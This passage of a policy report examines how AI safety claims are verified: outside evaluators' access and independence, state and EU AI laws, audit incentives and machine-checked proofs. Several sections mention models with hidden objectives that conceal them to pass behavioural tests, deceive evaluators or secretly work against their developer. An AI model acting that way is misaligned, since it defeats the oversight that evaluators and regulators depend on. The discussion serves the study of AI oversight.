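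Charnock and colleagues argue that more of one kind of access usually can't make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger may be very hard to find by sending queries, even for someone who has read all the training data, and an evaluator with only a few days can't use a thousand pages of documents. The reviews above illustrate this. The DeepMind team had three months but hardly any private information, and couldn't even establish which system they were assessing. METR got answers to its questions about Opus 4.6 but sent Anthropic its first draft after only two weeks.

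Companies have often given outsiders less access than the lowest level. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 working days in the table. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internals of a commercial model that its developer keeps private. They believe AL2 is already feasible, because developers can provide it through a controlled connection and protect confidential information with contracts. Their account of current practice relies on public documents, so some evaluators may have had more access than it shows.

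OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. In June 2026, it gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions. This access covers several items in AL1. But METR (2026) discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

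The amount of work also varies widely. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them, compared with about 80 for the DeepMind review. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later said the agents' analyses often left out important details or were overconfident.

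### Who should pay the evaluators?

Most organisations that do this work are small nonprofits. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry that small assessors can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. An assessor may need the next contract, hold shares from an earlier job at the company, or hope to work there later. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and which failed to act on signs of fraud.

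METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from the leading AI companies, but personal and professional ties can also create conflicts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead Hugging Face investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well qualified to examine the models.

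The DeepMind reviewers with the most relevant experience noticed more problems on first reading, so excluding everyone who has worked in the field would probably make reviews worse. But personal ties could make evaluators more willing to accept a company's explanations, and nobody has measured how often that happens. Publishing the ties at least lets readers take them into account.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and proposed that, as a first step, companies let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI. At the end of the month, NPR reports, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord left the companies to choose the evaluator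 and agree the terms.

Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Perhaps the most important difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. It may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable report than an evaluator with no other connection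 to Anthropic.

### Who controls what they publish?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also promised them editorial independence. But both companies sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

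Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

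Commercial secrecy can conflict with safety reporting because the same fact can matter to both. For example, a detail about training might help a competitor and also explain why a model learned to cheat. A company could therefore hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it is commercially sensitive. Letting evaluators say when a redaction weakens their conclusions is a sensible remedy, since readers then know to be more cautious even without knowing what was removed.

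Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson said they had broken the company's rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

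The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. The researchers may have told evaluators something they thought it was necessary to share but the company considered forbidden. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, employees who don't know exactly what they may share will probably say less. A company could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators.

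### What the companies have agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them. The METR staff cannot see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and normally cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

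OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks there, with about eight more planned for early 2027. The terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are more restrictive than those of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | An important limit |
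|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
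| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo can interview. This could easily distort the findings. If 5 of 100 employees know about a problem, an evaluator who picks 20 at random has about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the 20, that chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and the evaluator can't calculate it.

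thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised, and that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers have made similar criticisms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what evaluators can examine. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

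Apollo has some protection against a misleading result. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can report which questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

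## Do AI laws require proof of safety or only documents?

OpenAI and Anthropic can bargain over what evaluators see partly because California's main law on frontier AI does not require outside review. Laws of this kind mostly require a developer to write a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. Illinois will soon require audits too, but the auditors will mainly check whether the developer followed its own plan.

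| Law | What the company must do or claim | Evidence it can offer | Who checks | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Declare that the system meets the Act's requirements | Technical records and, usually, its own assessment | Usually the company itself | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading the authorities |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Its own tests and reports | The European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
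| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | The plan and summaries of its own assessments | No required reviewer; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A safety plan, tests and a statement of compliance | A yearly outside auditor | The attorney general could have sued |
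| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | As in California, plus an audit | A yearly outside auditor from 2028 | Up to $3 million per violation |

### California lets companies write their own tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

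The plan must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for these. Suppose a company plans to ask each new model ten questions about making a pathogen, and to release the model if it refuses them all. If the model refuses all ten and the company reports this accurately, the company has followed its plan. But ten refusals show only, at 95% confidence, that the model would help with fewer than about 26% of such requests.

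If a company promises a month of testing by expert biologists but stops after three weeks, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own plan, even though it knows far more about its model than a rival that promised little testing and kept to its plan. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Publicity gives companies a reason to promise more, because anyone can compare their plans, and a company that materially changes its plan has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is a weak deterrent, because a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that faces these duties.

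SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that tests its model carefully but wrongly concludes that it is harmless has not broken this rule. This exception is fair because such claims are so hard to check, but it limits the rule to dishonesty and carelessness, so the rule doesn't cover many dangerous mistakes.

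The attorney general will often need help from someone inside the company to catch a false statement. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive such reports, so these protections may not cover disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers.

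The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required more. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down and a plan detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

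The company with ten questions would probably have fallen short of SB 1047, which required it to take "reasonable care" in testing whether its model was dangerous. A court could have judged the test itself, as well as whether the company did what it had promised. But reasonable care is not proof of safety, and the auditor would have found it as hard as everyone else does to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

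### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The company will publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state. New York had required only one audit, when a developer grew large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

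These audits could catch the company that stopped its testing a week early. They would also fill a gap at OpenAI, where none of the four evaluators announced in November will check whether it follows its own safety commitments. But at the company with ten questions, an auditor could confirm that staff asked all ten and report full compliance. Railway auditors worked in much the same way before the Ladbroke Grove crash.

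TechNet, an industry group, objected on nearly opposite grounds. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, was satisfied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet has a point about standards, because without them the easiest audit to defend is one that covers only what the company wrote down. A large accounting firm could do that without learning much about the model.

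### Europe can examine the model

The structure of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is based largely on European product safety law. Anyone who supplies AI for a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, has to manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The supplier then assesses whether the system meets these requirements and signs a declaration that it does. An outside organisation authorised by a national government, called a notified body, is involved mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, or in some cases when it identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Most high-risk AI will therefore come with a supplier's declaration instead of a certificate, as the first section's ISO/IEC vocabulary defines those terms.

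Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be and no method for checking one. A supplier could provide a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the answer. Suppose a recruiter sees the words "career break" highlighted on a rejected application. The system may have relied on those words, or the map may be wrong. The supplier could remove the words and see whether the decision changes, or measure whether recruiters catch more bad decisions with the map than without it, but Article 14 doesn't specify either test.

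The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, a provider writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and in most cases uses independent outside evaluators. It may go without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified.

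So far this resembles California's law, but the Commission can also evaluate a model directly and demand access to it, including its source code. Its fines are also much larger, up to €600 million for a company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion. These powers make it possible to check the substance of safety claims, but the Commission still needs staff who can do this, and access to a model's internals does not by itself reveal a hidden objective.

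The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

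### Congress has not decided

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to show that their models are safe. The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into law and has supporters in both parties, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) lists it among three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers, because they would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

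OpenAI proposed a federal system in June. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the company could release the model anyway if the centre missed a deadline. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement is only as strong as the centre's ability to keep up. The plan's yearly audits would check whether a company follows its own framework but not whether its public report omits anything. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a release after a failed test.

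Khan's larger worry is that Congress could abolish the state rules on the day it passes a bill and then wait years for the federal tests. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws, but nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the risks a federal law would cover, such as loss of control. SB 53 requires little proof, but it is already in force.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for what results when a law depends on claims that outsiders cannot check. A safety claim is fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 1,000 dangerous requests and concludes that the model has no hidden objective. If the requests are secret, an independent party cannot reproduce the check. Publishing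 them would solve that problem, but the claim would still be fragile because a model with a hidden objective might refuse them too.

Seth and Sankarapu measure the audit gap by ranking evaluators' access on five levels, from lowest to highest: queries, documents, partial access to internals, full access, and checks by the state. For each law, they compare the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes with the level evaluators routinely get. They code a law green if evaluators routinely get at least the assumed level. If evaluators get less, the law is amber when special access arrangements could close the gap, and red when such arrangements could not close it with the tools evaluators now widely use.

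They applied this to 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary codes and companies' own frameworks.

| Code | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Partly green | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | 16 | Article 55 of the EU AI Act; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | 3 | The EU's high-risk rules; SB 53; SB 1047 |
| Not coded | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

AI Verify did best because most of what it asks for can be tested, such as whether a system treats two groups differently. SB 1047 was rated red, even though it required audits, because it also required methods that nobody was using.

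Much of this coding depends on judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access level (sending queries and reading documents), yet one is amber and the other is red. Several other instruments, including a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, assume only that someone can send queries. Evaluators routinely have that access, so the formula would make these instruments green, but they are amber. The colours seem to reflect how hard the underlying claims are to verify as much as the gap between A and V. Seth and Sankarapu say the coding depends partly on what evaluators ought to be able to do. They also checked only 4 of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts.

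One of those four was SB 53, which they describe as having no civil penalties, but the enacted law has penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They also read SB 53 as requiring claims about the absence of hidden objectives. The law requires a company to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading control, but not to declare that a model has no hidden objective. A company can therefore comply by reporting that it looked for hidden objectives and is unsure whether the model has any.

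This points to a different reading, acknowledged by Seth and Sankarapu, that legislators may have deliberately asked for plans and records because they knew nobody could prove the stronger claims. The problem then arises when a company, court or customer treats compliance as evidence that the model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu's most practical suggestion would help under either reading. They propose that laws state which claims behavioural tests can support and set a different standard for claims that something is absent.

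Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, and their paper does not include a competing interests statement. They recommend that evaluators start using evidence from inside models, which would benefit a company that sold such analysis. Anyone can check the main argument against the laws, so it does not depend on who employs them, but someone independent should recode the colours.

### New York City tried mandatory audits

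New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, so its law is a useful test of how such a rule works in practice. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates must have them independently audited every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a ratio at which a tool fails, but the employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

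Reviewers can check this claim much more easily than most claims about frontier models, because they need only records of who applied and whom the tool selected. If access were the main obstacle to good audits, the law should have worked well.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces or strongly influences human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Eighteen reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer, and Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

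Almost all the ratios in the posted reports were above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers that received bad results may have decided that the law did not cover their tools and posted nothing.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how New York City enforced its law on automated hiring tools. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the city had caught at most 6% of them. The city also relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they had little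 chance of complaining.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks the scope of New York's law was too narrow to change much of what employers do. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment can protect AI companies more than the public. New York's experience suggests that giving auditors better access to frontier AI will achieve little if companies decide whether the law applies to them and officials rarely check. Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem by using computing power and revenue to decide who is covered, and a handful of large developers are much easier to watch than every employer in New York.

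### Should private auditors hold licences?

Governments also have to decide who will do the auditing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments specify the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while competing private regulators would have a reason to develop better and faster methods.

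Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a voluntary version with "independent verification organisations". California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of a Californian bill on the subject. An early version of the bill would have rewarded developers if an approved organisation certified their models. If someone later sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this presumption as they amended the bill.

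The version Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which does not require anyone to have an audit. If a company has one and is later sued over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) predicts that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. An audit could also help the person suing, if the auditor found a problem and the company ignored it. Much depends on whether judges read the audit. In the discrimination cases that Edelman and colleagues studied, judges often accepted a company's policy without asking whether it worked.

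The law also defines an audit as an examination of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 53, the auditor would again be checking the company against its own plan.

A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from auditing AI. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), but the final law does not. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered officials to open the register in 2027 and asked experts whether verification organisations should work inside frontier companies.

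In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy researcher Keller Scholl thinks the approach repeats a mistake from finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. The agencies were private, expert and approved by the government. But if an analyst refused to give a bundle the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Scholl explains that a strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

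Scholl expects AI to be worse in one respect, because its buyers may be happy with a lenient auditor. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, whereas people who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they might be inside when it burns.

Letting companies shop for an auditor makes certification less reliable even when every auditor is honest. The strong review in the first section passed 20 of every 100 unsafe systems, which left a 2.2% chance that a certified system was unsafe. Suppose a company can hire another equally good auditor after each failure and show the public only the pass. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, 49 of every 100 unsafe systems will pass within three attempts, and the chance that a certified system is unsafe rises to about 5%. Adding independent reviewers would reduce this risk if a system had to satisfy all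 of them rather than just one.

Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor register, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, because the agencies had a long record of loan defaults to learn from and AI auditors have no record of catastrophes. This difference probably strengthens Scholl's argument, since an auditor who approves a dangerous model may never be proved wrong, or only by a disaster.

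### Which rules would answer the objection?

SB 813 forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on their findings. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year. The state can also end an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest or poor work, though it can act on poor work only if someone notices it. SB 813 does not stop developers from choosing their own auditors or require them to publish audits they dislike.

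Laws could require developers to disclose every audit they begin, including those they abandon. In the example above, the public would then see two failures before the pass. Companies and governments could also pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund works best if the companies do not control its choices.

The most direct remedy is for a public body to assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make private auditors inventive. It would end competition to please clients, but a regulator could keep auditors competing to find flaws by planting known flaws in test systems and shifting work to the auditors who find the most.

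There is good evidence that rules like these can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it does not show how much each change contributed.

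Regulators could copy most of this for AI, but the United States has only about five frontier developers, so they may not need a market. Khan suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent. Repeated measurement is the hardest part to copy. A second inspector can put another probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading. A second evaluator can likewise retest a claim such as "this model refuses these requests". But two evaluators could agree that a model has no hidden objective only because it deceived them both.

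## Can tools let people verify what they cannot follow themselves?

People can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, and a computer can do the checking when the proof is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof.

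### What people still had to check

A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. If Claude had included a false step, by mistake or on purpose, the kernel would have rejected it. People only had to check that the theorem was the one they wanted proved, that the proof rested on acceptable assumptions, and that the kernel worked.

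The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" even if it states something else. In this case, Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to fit. The communities' announcement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), reports that two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.

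Lean lets authors add their own assumptions, including false ones, or skip a step by writing "sorry", but a single command lists everything a theorem assumes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also had a second, separately written kernel check the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results the proof depends on.

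The second kernel matters because Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. Separately written programs can share mistakes, as those written by Knight and Leveson's students did. But two of the programs that checked this proof have been formally proved never to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The statement could also contain an error, but it is short and many experts can read it.

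These checks confirmed the result without explaining it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet.

### When the proof and the claim differ

People can still disagree about what a machine-checked proof has established. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations physicists use to describe subatomic forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the kind of existence proved is too weak to count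 under the problem's official description unless the proof also establishes other properties. Both sides can accept every line of the code, so Lean cannot settle this dispute.

The written explanation may also differ from the proof that the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. The model supplied the correct factors and Lean accepted the result, which did not confirm the original argument.

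Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one step, the paper claims a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. In another, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and the theorem proved in Lean would hold even if it were. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

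The readable version of an argument may give different reasons from the version a computer checked. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but engineers use the reasons in a safety case. Before replacing a pump's battery, for example, they need to know which claims depended on the old one. If the readable safety case doesn't match the checked version, they may rely on a reason that nobody has verified.

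### What would a proof of safety need?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using proofs to make AI safe. The proposed system has a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will satisfy that statement.

A model with a hidden objective may pass behavioural tests by concealing it, but this gains it nothing if it has to prove that each action is safe before taking it. Proofs also cover situations that no tester has thought of. The Riemann proof makes this approach more practical than it once seemed, because it shows that an AI can write an extremely long proof that people can check in a day.

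Critics mainly object that nobody has a formal statement of real-world safety or a faithful model of the world. The table compares what people had to check for the Riemann hypothesis with what they would have to check for the claim that a flat battery will not leave a patient without a drug.

| What people must check | Riemann hypothesis | Drug pump |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what we mean? | Experts had already vetted a short definition | How long an interruption is harmful, for which drug and which patient? |
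| Are the assumptions acceptable? | Three standard axioms | Battery wear, nurses' response times, noise on the ward and anything else that matters |
| Does the proof describe the real thing? | The theorem is itself the subject | The real pump and ward have to match their descriptions |
| Does the checker work? | Several kernels agreed | The same kernels would do |

Suppose engineers prove that the drug will keep flowing, assuming that the alarm sounds ten minutes before the battery dies and that a nurse always arrives within ten minutes. Lean would accept the proof, but patients in the far beds would still lose their drug at night, when the nurse needs twelve minutes to reach them.

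An AI company would find it even harder to prove that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. It would need a formal definition of "help" that covers every possible answer, and a formal description of what each reader already knows and could do with that answer. If either were wrong, the proof could be valid and the claim still false.

Engineers can do much better with narrower claims about software. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Lean to check Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the engineers build a model of Cedar, prove security properties of the model, and test it against the production code. The proofs cover the model completely, but the evidence that they apply to the code customers use still comes from testing.

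The same method could support the modest claim suggested earlier, that an AI model cannot move money without a person's approval. Engineers could prove that the payment software never releases money without a valid approval, whatever the AI does. The proof would not show that the person had read the request or that nobody had stolen their password.

### Would formal logic improve safety cases?

Engineers could also translate a safety case's argument into formal logic and have a computer check it for mistakes. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* reviewed 20 papers that proposed some form of this for safety, security or similar arguments. Several claimed benefits, but none provided substantial evidence that the benefits were real, or even that the mistakes a computer could catch were common.

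Graydon gives an example of a mistake that a computer would miss. The argument is that banks are next to rivers and the Desert Bank is a bank, so the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid if "bank" means the same thing throughout. A person immediately notices that it doesn't, but a computer treats both uses as the same symbol.

Real safety cases seem to contain many mistakes of this sort. Graydon re-examined the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three safety cases. They included 16 uses of the wrong reasons for a claim, 10 misleading or ambiguous uses of language and 5 omissions of key evidence. None of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly a matter of logical form, so a proof checker could not reliably have found any of them. But the two readers who found the fallacies may have been better at noticing some kinds than others.

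Fewer people can read an argument written in formal logic. A nurse who could have objected that ten minutes is too short at night will probably not find the ten-minute assumption in a page of symbols.

Rushby, one of the main supporters of formalisation, argued that a computer could check the logic and leave experts more time for the premises. Graydon replied that experts can't judge the premises without seeing how the argument uses them. For example, a measurement of how long a program takes may be sound only if nothing interrupts the program. Graydon credited Rushby with treating the benefits as a hypothesis to test, and suggested experiments that would time reviewers and count what they miss.

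AI has made it much easier to translate safety cases into formal language since Graydon wrote, but the translation may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics correctly. Their proof concerns the hardest cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI will make mistakes in ordinary ones. Safety cases are probably harder to translate than mathematics, though, because words such as "adequate" and "timely" have no agreed formal definition.

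### Can AI find the flaws that reviewers miss?

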